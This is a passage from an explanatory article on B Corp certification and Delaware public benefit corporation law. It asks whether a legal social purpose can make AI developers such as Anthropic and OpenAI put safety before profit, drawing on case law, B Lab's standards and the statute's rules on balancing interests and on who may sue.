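# B Corp certification and benefit corporation law: can a legal social purpose make companies put safety before profit?

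## The label, the legal form and the problem they address

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law consider a public benefit alongside the returns to shareholders. B Corp certification is a private label that the American non-profit B Lab awards to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. People often confuse the two, partly because B Lab helped create both. The difference matters more now that Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, have adopted the legal form. Their products could harm people who never bought them, and it is an open question whether a legal purpose can make such a company put safety before profit when the two conflict.

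### Certificate, statute and mission statement

"Certified B Corporation" is a trademark of B Lab. According to its *Certification Notice* (2024), B Lab licenses the mark to for-profit companies that complete an assessment and have B Lab verify the results. A company that loses its certification can no longer use the mark, but its directors' legal duties do not change. More than 10,700 companies in 104 countries are certified, according to McGraw Hill's *The Benefit Corporation Movement at 20*, and technology is among the least represented sectors.

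The benefit corporation is a legal form under state law. A company becomes one when its shareholders vote to amend its charter, the founding document it files with the state. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026* (2026), an annual survey from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, reports that forty-two states and the District of Columbia offer the form. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, calls its version the public benefit corporation (PBC) and requires each one to name a specific public benefit in its charter. Benefit corporations do not have to meet a performance standard, and they report on their own performance, according to B Lab's *Benefit Corporation vs. B Corp* (2023).

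The number of benefit corporations is hard to establish. The Grunin Center could confirm close to 7,000 from public records in 13 jurisdictions. More than 3,000 of those are in Colorado, where only about 1,000 were in good standing in April 2026. Delaware does not appear to publish a list.

B Lab requires every company it certifies to make a legal commitment to the people its business affects. A corporation in a state with a benefit corporation statute does this by becoming a benefit corporation, while cooperatives and limited liability companies can write the commitment into their own governing agreements. A company can also become a benefit corporation without seeking certification. In ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist*, one of the movement's founders explained that certification combines performance, accountability and transparency because the founders did not trust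 any one of them to work alone. A company that takes only the legal status gets the accountability and some of the transparency, but does not have to pass the performance test.

An ordinary company with a mission statement has neither the label nor the legal form. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock listing, but the motto was not legally binding, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares three statements that can look much alike to outsiders. Google DeepMind's aim to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" comes from its website. OpenAI's declaration that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" comes from the OpenAI Charter, which is a published set of principles, not the company's corporate charter. Only Anthropic's wording comes from a certificate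 of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives the purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for "the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic would have to amend its certificate to change that purpose, whereas Google DeepMind can quickly edit its web page.

Of the eight large AI developers profiled in the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), only Anthropic and the operating company of OpenAI are now benefit corporations. Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are ordinary for-profit businesses or parts of them. Elon Musk's xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024. It still described itself in court as a benefit corporation until at least May 2025, which suggests that few people were checking.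 Few smaller firms have adopted the form either. An older count by Idris, in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, found that 4 of 96 American generative AI start-ups were non-profits or benefit corporations.

No frontier developer appears to hold B Lab's certificate, though the evidence is indirect. The Future of Life Institute mentions no certificate for any of the eight developers. Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions or published a sustainability report, which would be odd for companies seeking a label that rests partly on environmental performance. Sama, an AI business that labels training data and does not build frontier models, does hold the certificate. AI News' *Sama Earns B Corp Recertification, Releases 2024 Impact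 Report* reported that its score rose from an initial 98.5 to 118.4, against a pass mark of 80. For frontier developers, then, any constraint has to come from the legal form.

### What directors owe to shareholders

Directors manage other people's money and have a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. Shareholder primacy is the idea that they should run the company for the shareholders' financial benefit. B Lab describes this as a strict rule that a director's only duty is to maximise shareholder value. In two famous cases that seem to support this description, the judges left directors more discretion than the quotable lines suggest.

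The older case concerns the Ford Motor Company, which in the summer of 1916 had a surplus of almost $112 million and could expect to earn more than $60 million the following year. Henry Ford, who controlled the board, planned to pay only the regular dividends, about $1.2 million a year. He also planned to spend heavily on new plant, including an iron smelter, and to cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued for a larger dividend and to stop the expansion. Ford's testimony hurt his case by leaving the judges with the impression that he thought the company had made too much money and ought to share it with the public.

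In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Ostrander (1919) wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". On this view, directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not change it. The court upheld the order to pay a special dividend but refused to stop the expansion, reasoning that "judges are not business experts" and that plans must often look far ahead. Henry Ford therefore kept his factories and his freedom to set prices. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence about stockholder profit gratuitous. The opinion gives some support to that reading, because Ostrander had already observed that, on the company's finances alone, refusing any further dividend looked arbitrary.

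The court's reluctance to second-guess the factories is an example of the business judgment rule. If directors inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in a decision, judges will not substitute their own view of whether it was wise.

The modern case shows the limit of that deference. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and sat on the board. In 2008, after eBay began to compete with craigslist, they staggered the board's elections so that fewer seats came up at once. They also adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it prohibitively expensive for an unwelcome buyer to acquire more shares. Finally, they issued new shares on terms that cut eBay's stake to 24.9%, just under the 25% it needed to elect a director alone.

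In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, applied a different test to each of three measures. It reviewed the staggered board under the business judgment rule, which ordinarily defers to directors' decisions. It asked whether the poison pill was a reasonable response to a real threat, because directors can use such devices to entrench themselves. It examined the share issue for overall fairness, because Newmark and Buckmaster stood on both sides of the deal. The court upheld the staggered board and rescinded the other two measures, according to Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

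Newmark and Buckmaster had defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge admired the sentiment but rejected the argument, because they had chosen a for-profit corporation and taken eBay's money, and so had to promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." In a less quoted passage, he wrote that under the business judgment rule the court will not question "rational judgments" that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture will eventually benefit stockholders. He added that if Newmark and Buckmaster had been the only stockholders affected, nobody would have been there to object. Anthropic is no longer in that position, if it ever was. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

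Together, the cases leave the directors of an ordinary company considerable freedom. They can pay for safety research, hold a product back for more testing or turn down a dangerous customer, provided they can give a rational explanation of how shareholders will eventually gain. This is usually easy, since accidents bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Ford and the craigslist directors got into trouble because they more or less admitted that they were not trying to give such an explanation. B Lab's description of the law is therefore too strong for everyday decisions. It is more accurate when a company is up for sale. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

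Directors of an ordinary company also face pressure outside the courts, because shareholders elect them and can replace them if they forgo too much profit.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

The label and the legal form are meant to address what economists call an externality, a harm that an activity causes to people who have no part in the transaction, such as a factory's pollution of a river. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the term when he explained to TIME in 2024 why the company had chosen an unusual structure. His examples were threats to national security, disruption of the economy and the risk that AI models develop autonomy. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, described the same tension in the release of a single model. A company benefits from each extra week that it has the best model on the market, but its safety researchers would be more confident in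 the model if they had another week to test it.

A company can make more money by releasing a product on time even when a delay would prevent harm greater than the lost profit. Suppose its engineers ask for more time to test a product that is ready for release. The delay would reduce profit by $500 million but spare outsiders $2 billion in expected harm (the possible damage multiplied by its probability). If the company released on time, it would expect to pay $100 million of that $2 billion in liability.

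A board that maximises profit compares the $500 million it would lose by waiting with the $100 million it would save in liability. Waiting would leave shareholders $400 million worse off, so the board releases the product. Outsiders then bear $1.9 billion of uncompensated harm, and the world is $1.5 billion poorer than if the company had waited. The board would wait only if it expected to pay at least $500 million, a quarter of the harm, but in this example liability law makes it pay a twentieth.

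A board that is free to consider harm to outsiders may delay the release, even if it cares less about them than about shareholders. Dividing $400 million by $1.9 billion gives about 0.21, so the board will choose the delay if it values a dollar of uncompensated harm at more than 21 cents. At ten cents, it will still release the product as before. This is roughly what it means in practice for the PBC form to give directors "a flexibility, not a mandate", as Israel told TIME.

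The ordinary board could also lawfully delay if its directors judged in good faith that a disaster would cost shareholders the missing $400 million in some other way, for instance through a collapse in customers' trust. The legal form makes the most difference when directors want to delay even though they do not believe the delay will ever pay for itself. A PBC's directors can record in the minutes that they are delaying for safety despite the expected loss, whereas directors of an ordinary company who did so would give shareholders grounds for a suit like eBay's.

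Both boards' decisions also depend on their estimate of the harm. If the directors put it at $300 million instead of $2 billion, releasing the product looks like the better choice even when they count harm to outsiders in full, and changing the company's legal form will not correct an estimate that is too low.

### From AND1 to Delaware

The people behind the benefit corporation were responding to what happened after a company was sold, not to a lawsuit or dangerous technology. Jay Coen Gilbert and Bart Houlahan sold their clothing company, AND1, in 2005. According to McGraw Hill, they then watched the new owners dismantle its fair-labour practices, community commitments and employee benefits, none of which the company's legal structure protected. This problem differs from the one at craigslist, where a shareholder stopped the directors from pursuing a social aim. AND1's founders had pursued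 their aims without legal trouble, but those aims lapsed when the company changed hands.

In 2006 the two men and a friend from college, Andrew Kassoy, founded B Lab. They began with the certificate. B Lab writes that they came to see ordinary company law as an obstacle for businesses that wanted to commit themselves to more than profit, so they drafted a new legal status and campaigned for states to adopt it. Maryland passed the first statute in 2010, the year of the craigslist decision. Delaware followed in 2013 with a version that is looser in some respects. Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024) quotes an article about OpenAI in which Kassoy complained that a Delaware PBC has to report on its social impact only every two years and may choose its own measurements.

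In 2020 Delaware made it easier for publicly traded companies to become public benefit corporations (PBCs), and more of its companies have since done so, according to the Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2025). Anthropic's founders set up the company as a PBC in 2021. OpenAI moved its business into a PBC in October 2025.

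## What B Corp certification requires and how it is checked

For most of its history, B Lab awarded the B Corp label based on points. A company filled in the B Impact Assessment, a long online questionnaire about its governance, workers, customers, community and environment, and B Lab verified the answers. The pass mark was 80 points, according to B Lab's *Guidance for all B Corps due to recertify in 2025/2026*. No single area had a minimum, so a company could make up for a poor environmental record by treating its staff well. Since early 2026, B Lab has been moving companies to a system in which they must meet minimum requirements in every area, as judged by an outside auditor.

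### Why B Lab dropped the score

The best-known dispute about the old system concerns Nespresso, the coffee-capsule business of the Swiss food group Nestlé. B Lab certified Nespresso in 2022 with about 84 points, two years after a British television documentary showed children working on Guatemalan farms that supplied it with coffee. Fair World Project, an American campaign group, led a public protest against the certification, and some B Corps joined in.

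In February 2025 Dr. Bronner's, a Californian soap maker with one of the highest scores of any B Corp, said it would give up the label. It objected to sharing a logo with multinationals such as Nespresso and Unilever's Australian business. In its view, these companies had poor labour and environmental records and no credible outside certification of their supply chains.

B Lab answers complaints about multinationals by arguing that the movement needs large companies because their impact is large. It denies that it rewrote its standards to suit them, and notes that larger companies face more requirements, and stricter ones. The old system already set some extra conditions for the very largest companies. According to B Lab's *Foundation Requirements and Scoping*, those with annual revenue of $5 billion or more also had to pass a review of controversial issues. This is a reasonable case for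 letting multinationals apply, but Dr. Bronner's objected mostly to how little they had to prove once they did.

B Lab announced the review of its standards in December 2020, before it certified Nespresso, so the dispute did not prompt the overhaul. It wanted to know whether more specific requirements on key topics would help the label keep distinguishing leading companies from the rest. It published the new standards on 8 April 2025, after four years of consultation. B Lab's *The new B Corp Standards are here, and they mean (better) business* reports more than 26,000 pieces of feedback. The new standards replace the score with a set of requirements that a company either meets or does not. This closes the offsetting loophole, but shoppers can no longer tell an outstanding company from one that barely passed.

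B Lab has revised the standards twice since then, according to its change log. Version 2.1 (August 2025) added a set of questions about risky practices. Version 2.2 (February 2026) changed only the rules on excluded industries and one threshold in the legal requirement. B Lab's guidance still mostly refers to the standards as V2.1.

Few companies have been through the new process so far. The first nine companies passed under the new standards in June 2026 (BusinessGreen, *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards*, 2026). By early September, the first 20 in the United Kingdom had also passed, out of more than 3,000 B Corps there (Sillitoe, *New chapter for B Corp*, 2026). Worldwide, there are about 10,700 B Corps, which employ over a million people, an average of roughly a hundred each (B Lab, *B Corp Turns 20*, 2026). Nearly all of them were still certified under the points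 test in early September.

### Who can apply

Under B Lab's *Foundation Requirements*, an applicant must have operated for at least 12 months, obey local and national law, give B Lab accurate information and agree to publish its performance. It must also sign a "Declaration of Interdependence", a statement of the B Corp movement's aims.

A company cannot certify if it earns 1% or more of its revenue from fossil fuel production, gambling, pornography, prisons, tobacco or weapons. Financial companies must keep their holdings in these industries below 1% of the assets they manage, and power companies must get less than half of their energy from fossil fuels. The 2025 rule also excluded marketing and consulting firms that earned more than 1% of their revenue from any one of these industries. In February 2026 B Lab narrowed the rule to direct involvement, replaced the wording about being "linked"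 to harm with a fixed list of products and services, and stated that management consulting, legal and other professional services were no longer ineligible.

The weapons exclusion is the one most likely to matter to an AI developer, because some developers sell their models to armed forces. A general-purpose model is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so a developer's eligibility would depend largely on how B Lab applied its list to military uses of software.

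B Lab handles less serious risks through 14 yes-or-no questions about matters such as hazardous chemicals, single-use plastic, forced labour in the supply chain and deaths at work. A "yes" never disqualifies a company, but it can require what B Lab calls due diligence, or steps to identify, prevent and reduce harm. The answers appear on the company's public profile. B Lab's *Managing negative impact through the Foundation Requirement* gives the example of a small company that earns half its revenue from alcohol. The company has to assess which human rights issues its business raises, consider whether its customers' health is one of them, write a strategy and evaluate it over time. Companies with fewer than ten workers and less than $2 million in revenue are generally exempt.

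### Seven topics over five years

The standards center on requirements in seven areas, which B Lab calls impact topics. A company must meet the requirements in all seven, though the details vary with its size and sector.

| Impact topic | What a company must do |
|---|---|
| Purpose and stakeholder governance | Define a purpose, build it into strategy, have the board monitor it, and handle complaints from the people it affects |
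| Climate action | Plan for limiting warming to 1.5°C; larger companies must also measure emissions and set independently validated targets |
| Human rights | Work out how its operations and suppliers may harm people, and act to prevent or reduce that harm |
| Fair work | Provide good jobs, fair pay practices and a way for workers to influence decisions |
| Environmental stewardship and circularity | Assess its environmental damage and reduce it, including among suppliers |
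| Justice, equity, diversity and inclusion | Make its workplace and its value chain more inclusive |
| Government affairs and collective action | Disclose lobbying positions and political contributions; the largest companies must publish their taxes country by country |

A company can meet these requirements in stages. It must meet the "Year 0" requirements to be certified, then further ones by Year 3 and Year 5, while continuing to meet the earlier ones. A human rights strategy, for example, is due by Year 3. B Lab expected companies to improve over time under the old system, but now, as Sillitoe points out, it requires them to.

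These rules might not have kept Nespresso out, but they would have made it harder to get in, because a company can no longer use points from elsewhere to cover a weakness in human rights. B Lab's *Updates to new standards from second public consultation stage* (2025) explains that companies must now identify priority suppliers by their most serious effects on human rights, set targets for reducing those effects and monitor progress. Larger companies must also remedy actual harm. But the same document shows that B Lab softened its draft in several places. It made the requirements on suppliers' living wages less prescriptive and dropped a requirement for repeated human rights impact assessments, which B Lab argued use up resources better spent on action. A coffee company can also still meet such requirements without the independent supply chain certification that Dr. Bronner's wanted.

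### How auditors check

Under the old system, B Lab wrote the rules, judged the applicants and collected their fees. Outside auditors now judge the applicants, although B Lab still approves the auditors and assigns one to each company. *Certifying on the New B Lab Standards* (Brown, 2025) describes the process. The company registers, and B Lab checks that it is eligible and agrees which subsidiaries and brands the certificate will cover. The company then assesses itself against the standards and submits the result. An auditor spends one to ten days examining the company, on site or remotely, and reports any requirements the company has not met.

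Whether the company can be certified right away depends on how serious the failures are. If it has overlooked a few employees who should have received a living wage, the auditor treats this as a minor lapse, and the company can be certified based on a plan to correct it. If it has no method for setting fair wages, it has to fix that before it can be certified. A minor lapse left uncorrected becomes a major one at the next audit. B Lab expects the whole process to take two to six months.

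The certificate lasts five years, up from three under the old system. Auditors return to the smallest companies in Years 3 and 5 and will probably visit larger ones every year, though they will not inspect every site. Companies must also publish an annual report on their social and environmental performance, according to the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody.

B Lab bases its requirements for auditors on ISO 17021-1, an international standard for organisations that certify management systems. Audits of this type are good at showing whether a company has a procedure and follows it, but they are not designed to test whether its products are safe.

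### The legal requirement

To be certified, a company must also add two clauses to its constitution. One gives it the purpose of creating a material positive impact on society or the environment, and the other requires its directors to consider everyone the business affects. B Lab's *FR2* requires these clauses to be in the main governing document, such as the articles of incorporation. Bylaws or board guidelines are not enough, presumably because a board can often change them without asking shareholders. A majority or supermajority of shareholders must usually approve the amendment. Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect already taken this step by becoming benefit corporations.

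Most small companies must make the change before they certify. A company with more than $10 million in annual revenue or more than 50 full-time employees can certify first, and then has a period of grace:

- 90 days for limited liability companies and businesses set up by contract
- one year for corporations in places without a benefit corporation law, and for companies in France, Colombia and Ecuador
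- two years for companies in other places where the benefit corporation is available

A large American corporation could therefore display the label for up to two years while its directors still had only their ordinary duties. But a company that does not meet the requirement eventually loses its certification, as Etsy, the online marketplace, did in 2017 after declining to become a benefit corporation.

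In some countries the law does not let a company adopt such clauses voluntarily. B Lab then accepts a signed commitment to adopt them once the law permits. It is stricter with companies listed on a stock exchange. They cannot certify until B Lab has analysed the local law, and if they cannot yet adopt the clauses, they must announce on their websites that they intend to. A B Corp in one of these countries may have met every performance requirement without having changed its directors' duties.

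A more basic limit is that the clauses create new rights only for shareholders, according to B Lab's more detailed guidance. Directors must consider the neighbours of a factory, for instance, but those neighbours gain no right to sue if the directors ignore them. B Lab's *The legal requirement for Certified B Corporations* says the requirement keeps companies "legally accountable to all of their stakeholders", including workers, customers and communities. For a company whose products might harm outsiders, the detailed guidance describes the clauses more accurately.

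The clauses should outlast a change of owner, the problem AND1's founders had faced. B Lab requires a company to report a takeover or stock market listing within 90 days, which may lead to a new audit. But B Lab cannot stop the new owners from giving up the label or, with enough votes, amending the articles again.

### Losing the label

B Lab's only real penalty is to withdraw a company's certificate, which also removes the company from its public directory. It cannot fine a company or order it to withdraw a product. In 2024 B Lab withdrew the certificates of four agencies in the advertising group Havas after the group took on the oil company Shell as a client. Under the new system, auditors investigate complaints, including those about misuse of the logo, and B Lab's *Frequently asked questions* state that B Lab does not control the outcome. The auditor can give the company a fixed period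 to fix the problem.

Since 27 September 2026, EU member states have had to apply the Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition (ECGT), which restricts environmental claims in marketing. A company that sells to consumers in the EU can display a private sustainability label only if the label is based on a certification scheme with independent checks. The British law firm Stephens Scown explains that the old B Corp system was vulnerable under this rule because B Lab itself decided who passed. Another firm, Bates Wells, warned that a British B Corp selling to EU consumers might commit an unfair commercial practice if it kept showing the mark without recertifying. Bird & Bird's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on the Empowering Consumers Directive* found no exception for goods already on the market, so the rule also covers old packaging.

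Existing B Corps could keep the label by recertifying under the new standards during 2026, paying the fee even if their three-year cycle had not ended, or by signing an amendment promising to recertify on their original date. Those that did neither would lose the logo. The *ECGT Calendar* from Sistema B, B Lab's partner organisation in Latin America, describes the amendment as carrying greater legal risk given the European rules. B Lab would not guarantee that companies still on the old standards faced "no risk" from EU regulators.

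The directive lets a consumer authority act against a company that displays the B Corp logo without the required checks. This protects shoppers' ability to trust the logo. But the authority cannot use the directive to make a certified company pursue its purpose, or to make a company that has dropped the label keep meeting its standards.

### What an AI developer would have to show

The standards address AI in one of their 14 risk questions, where B Lab asks whether the company distributed "a digital product that uses artificial intelligence" in the past financial year. None of the seven impact topics is about AI, product safety or data protection. B Lab says the 14 questions cover risky practices that the standards do not specifically address elsewhere, which is a fairly clear sign that it has no separate requirements for AI.

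The AI question is also very broad because it has no threshold, whereas a company that sells hazardous chemicals answers "yes" only if they bring in at least 10% of its revenue. A florist whose app includes a chatbot would give the same answer as the developer of the model behind it. For a small company, that answer may add a human rights assessment or a more formal way of handling complaints. For a very large one, it may add nothing, because the due diligence requirements already apply to companies of that size. B Lab's own example is a very large chemicals seller, which gets no new requirements but has to consider the chemicals in an environmental assessment it already had to do. A developer the size of OpenAI or Anthropic would probably be in the same position. It would have to consider AI in its existing assessments, and its public profile would show that it distributes AI products, which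 the public already knows.

Certification would still require a large developer to publish a human rights policy, assess its most serious effects on people and, by Year 3, adopt a strategy for dealing with them. The developer would have to offer a complaints channel and protect people who used it from retaliation. It would also have to measure its greenhouse gas emissions, set validated targets for them, and disclose its main lobbying positions, which would help people follow the politics of AI regulation. If B Lab classed it as a service company, it would also have to screen its business customers and their projects for possible harm to human rights, which could cover a customer that wanted a model for surveillance.

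B Lab's most promising requirement for safety, added in 2025, replaced a broader assessment of topics outside the main seven. Large companies must identify important issues that the standards do not cover, set targets for them and report on progress every year. An AI developer could hardly leave out the risk that its models help someone carry out a cyberattack, or that they act against their users' instructions. But the company chooses the targets, and an auditor could accept either a promise to test every model before release or a promise to publish more research on safety.

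In the earlier example, a company's engineers want more time to test a product that is ready for release. An auditor could check that the company had listed accidents among its important issues and had a strategy for them that the board had reviewed. These checks are worthwhile, and a company that had never thought about accidents would fail them. However, none of the seven topics sets a level of risk at which the company must delay the release, or requires it to show the auditor its test results or how well it protects its models from theft. The checks may also come too late. A developer may release several generations of models before its Year 3 requirements fall due, and even an annual audit would usually come after the decision to release.

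Certification requires companies to obey the law, so a developer would also have to comply with any AI safety law that applied to it. B Lab would have a reason to remove a company that broke such a law, but the obligation comes from the legislature. B Lab says it may change the 14 questions and expand what it expects of companies that answer "yes", so it could later distinguish developers of powerful models from businesses that only use them.

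## What American benefit corporation law requires

Neither B Lab's standards nor the benefit corporation statutes set a level of risk at which a company must hold a product back. The statutes specify whose interests directors must consider and leave the decision to the directors. Delaware's version matters most for AI, because both Anthropic and OpenAI chose it. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* has eight short sections, §§ 361 to 368. A public benefit corporation (PBC) follows the same rules as other Delaware corporations on anything those sections do not cover.

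### The stated benefit

A Delaware PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Section 362 defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, charitable, cultural, economic, educational, environmental, literary, medical, religious, scientific, technological or of another kind, so a company could meet this requirement by naming the promotion of chess. The section also describes a PBC as a company intended to operate in "a responsible and sustainable manner", but does not define "responsible" or "sustainable".

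A company chooses the wording of its public benefit and can change it later. In its 2021 certificate, Anthropic promised to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026), who looked through copies of the company's Delaware filings. Later versions replace this phrase with the "long term benefit of humanity".

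In both versions, building AI is part of the benefit, so a director can argue that releasing a new model promotes the company's purpose, or that delaying it does. A company that wanted less room for argument could name a narrower benefit, such as reducing the risk that its products help someone carry out a cyberattack. Delaware's definition allows this because it covers reductions in negative effects.

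### The duty to balance

§ 365(a) contains the balancing duty. It requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances:

- the stockholders' financial interests
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects
- the specific public benefit in the certificate

The statute requires directors to balance three interests, but it does not rank or weight them, or guarantee a minimum for any of them. It therefore puts neither safety nor profit first.

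It also does not define "materially affected". For a factory, the phrase presumably covers the workers and the neighbours. For the developer of a widely used AI model, it could cover a large part of the population. The same model might help a patient by speeding up medical research and harm someone else by making it easier to defraud them of their savings. Even a director who did not care about profit would have to choose between these conflicting interests.

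In the earlier example, where a delay costs $500 million in profit and spares outsiders $2 billion in expected harm, the board chooses the delay if it values a dollar of uncompensated harm at more than about 21 cents. Section 365 does not set that value. A director who values that dollar of harm at ten cents and one who values it at a full dollar are both balancing, though they will vote differently. A director who gave outsiders no weight would not be balancing in any ordinary sense, but a plaintiff would struggle to prove this without an admission from the director.

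Joo (2025), in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?*, argues that directors of ordinary companies who neglect shareholders get into legal trouble only if they admit it. If he is right, a PBC's board could ignore the public just as easily by recording in its minutes that it had considered the public's interests.

### How a court would judge the decision

§ 365(b) treats directors as having met their fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if their balancing decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This protection is close to the business judgment rule for ordinary companies.

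To be informed, directors have to look at the important facts before they decide. In the delay example, they would have to see the engineers' estimate of the harm and find out how the engineers arrived at it. This may be the most useful part of the law for safety, because it gives directors a personal reason to want to see test results. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) goes further and proposes amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. Directors with such a committee would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned them. But unless the law also gave the committee a veto, the full board could still release the product despite the committee's warning.

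To be disinterested, directors must not have a personal stake that conflicts with their role. Under § 365(c), owning the company's stock does not create a conflict by itself, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. Suppose a director owns 0.1% of the company in the example. Waiting would cost shareholders $400 million, net of the saving in liability, and this director's share would be about $400,000. The law still treats the director as disinterested. Companies often pay directors in stock, so a stricter rule could disqualify much of the board. But under the current rule, the people who balance profit against safety may have a good deal of their own money riding on profit.

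The last test is very easy to pass, because a court asks only whether a sensible person could have approved the balance the board struck, not whether it was the best one. Joo's example of how far such deference can go is Occidental Petroleum, an ordinary Delaware company. It decided to build a $50 million museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and pledged another $35 million to run it. Shareholders sued, but the Delaware courts held that the business judgment rule protected the decision. They were satisfied by annual reports that described the good will the museum brought, and did not require the board to prove that it would benefit shareholders.

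Under these tests, the board in the example may delay the product, and a shareholder who sues over the lost profit will probably lose.

The board may also decide not to delay. It might reason that a competitor will release a similar product next week anyway, that the income will pay for safety research, or that customers need the product now. If the directors have read the engineers' estimate and have no conflict of interest, a court would very likely uphold this decision too. The board would be harder to defend if it refused to look at the estimate, or if its members had invested in a customer that was waiting for the product. Exposing outsiders to $2 billion of expected harm for $1 million in profit would also be hard to defend. Somewhere between $1 million and $500 million in profit, the decision becomes one that a sensible person could approve, but the statute doesn't specify where.

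Even directors who fail these tests may not have to pay damages. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors in advance from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or ones made in bad faith. Under § 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose if the director had no conflict of interest and the certificate does not provide otherwise. Where the certificate excuses directors in this way, a successful plaintiff could mostly hope for a court order, such as one that stops a release. To prevent the harm, the plaintiff would have to learn of a confidential decision early enough to get the order before the product was released.

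### The statement every two years

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its stated benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under § 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of whether the company succeeded.

The board thus sets the objectives, chooses how to measure progress and assesses the results. Experts told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that Anthropic's governance arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Section 366 gives every Delaware PBC much the same leeway. An AI developer could set an objective of publishing safety research, meet it comfortably and leave out of its statement to stockholders a release that its engineers had wanted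 to postpone. If it instead set an objective of finishing certain tests before every release, it would have to provide facts about whether it had done so, which would be far more informative.

The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. Under § 366, a PBC's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can require more frequent statements, publication, or the use of an outside standard or certification such as B Lab's.

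### Who may sue

A shareholder who thinks directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, which is a lawsuit on the company's behalf. Any money recovered normally goes to the company, not to the shareholder. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, owning one share is enough to bring such a suit, according to the online casebook library H2O. But under § 367, plaintiffs suing to enforce the balancing duty must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

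For a large company, the two thresholds are far apart. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for its Nasdaq listing, so $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that the offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. The listed-company rule therefore cuts the cost of qualifying by a factor of about 15,000. The $30 billion is approximate because Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) describes the valuation as fully diluted, so it includes shares the company has not yet issued, whereas § 367 counts only outstanding shares.

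Before the listing, only the 2% rule applied. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a plaintiff at that time would have needed a stake worth roughly $19 billion. Only a very large investor, or a group of them, could have sued over the balancing duty. The 2% rule is still the only one for any PBC that stays private, and the more such a company is worth, the fewer people can afford the stake needed to sue. For a listed company, the $2 million threshold is lower than the 2% threshold once the company is worth more than $100 million.

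Small investors can pool their shares. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each, worth $8,300 per person, would just qualify. If the share price doubled, they would need half as many shares. An advocacy group with $2 million to invest could also qualify, but if it bought its first shares after a dangerous release, it would be too late to bring a derivative suit over it. Delaware's general rule for derivative suits, § 327, requires plaintiffs to have owned stock at the time of the decision they are challenging, and § 367 leaves that rule in place.

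Members of the public, users of the company's products, and employees cannot bring such a suit unless they own shares. An employee with shares can join a suit, but only as an investor. Under § 365(b), directors also owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, but its directors owe people no duty under this law on that basis alone.

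Someone injured by a product may still have an ordinary claim against the company, such as one for negligence. The $100 million of liability in the delay example is for claims of this kind.

Joo shows how the same gap affects workers at Patagonia, a clothing company and California benefit corporation. Its articles commit it to a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment". In June 2024 it gave ninety customer-service employees 72 hours to choose between moving to one of seven cities and leaving with severance pay. Whether or not this broke the commitment, the employees had no right to sue over it. Joo adds that even a shareholder could not have enforced a purpose this vague.

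The article *To B or not to B* (2017) argues that some outside stakeholders, as well as shareholders, should have enforcement rights. Choosing those stakeholders is difficult when a company promises to benefit humanity, because everyone is a beneficiary. If any beneficiary could sue, some would sue to stop every release and others to speed it up. A narrower right, perhaps for a regulator or a designated safety organisation, would be more workable, but Delaware's statute does not provide one.

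### The 2020 amendments

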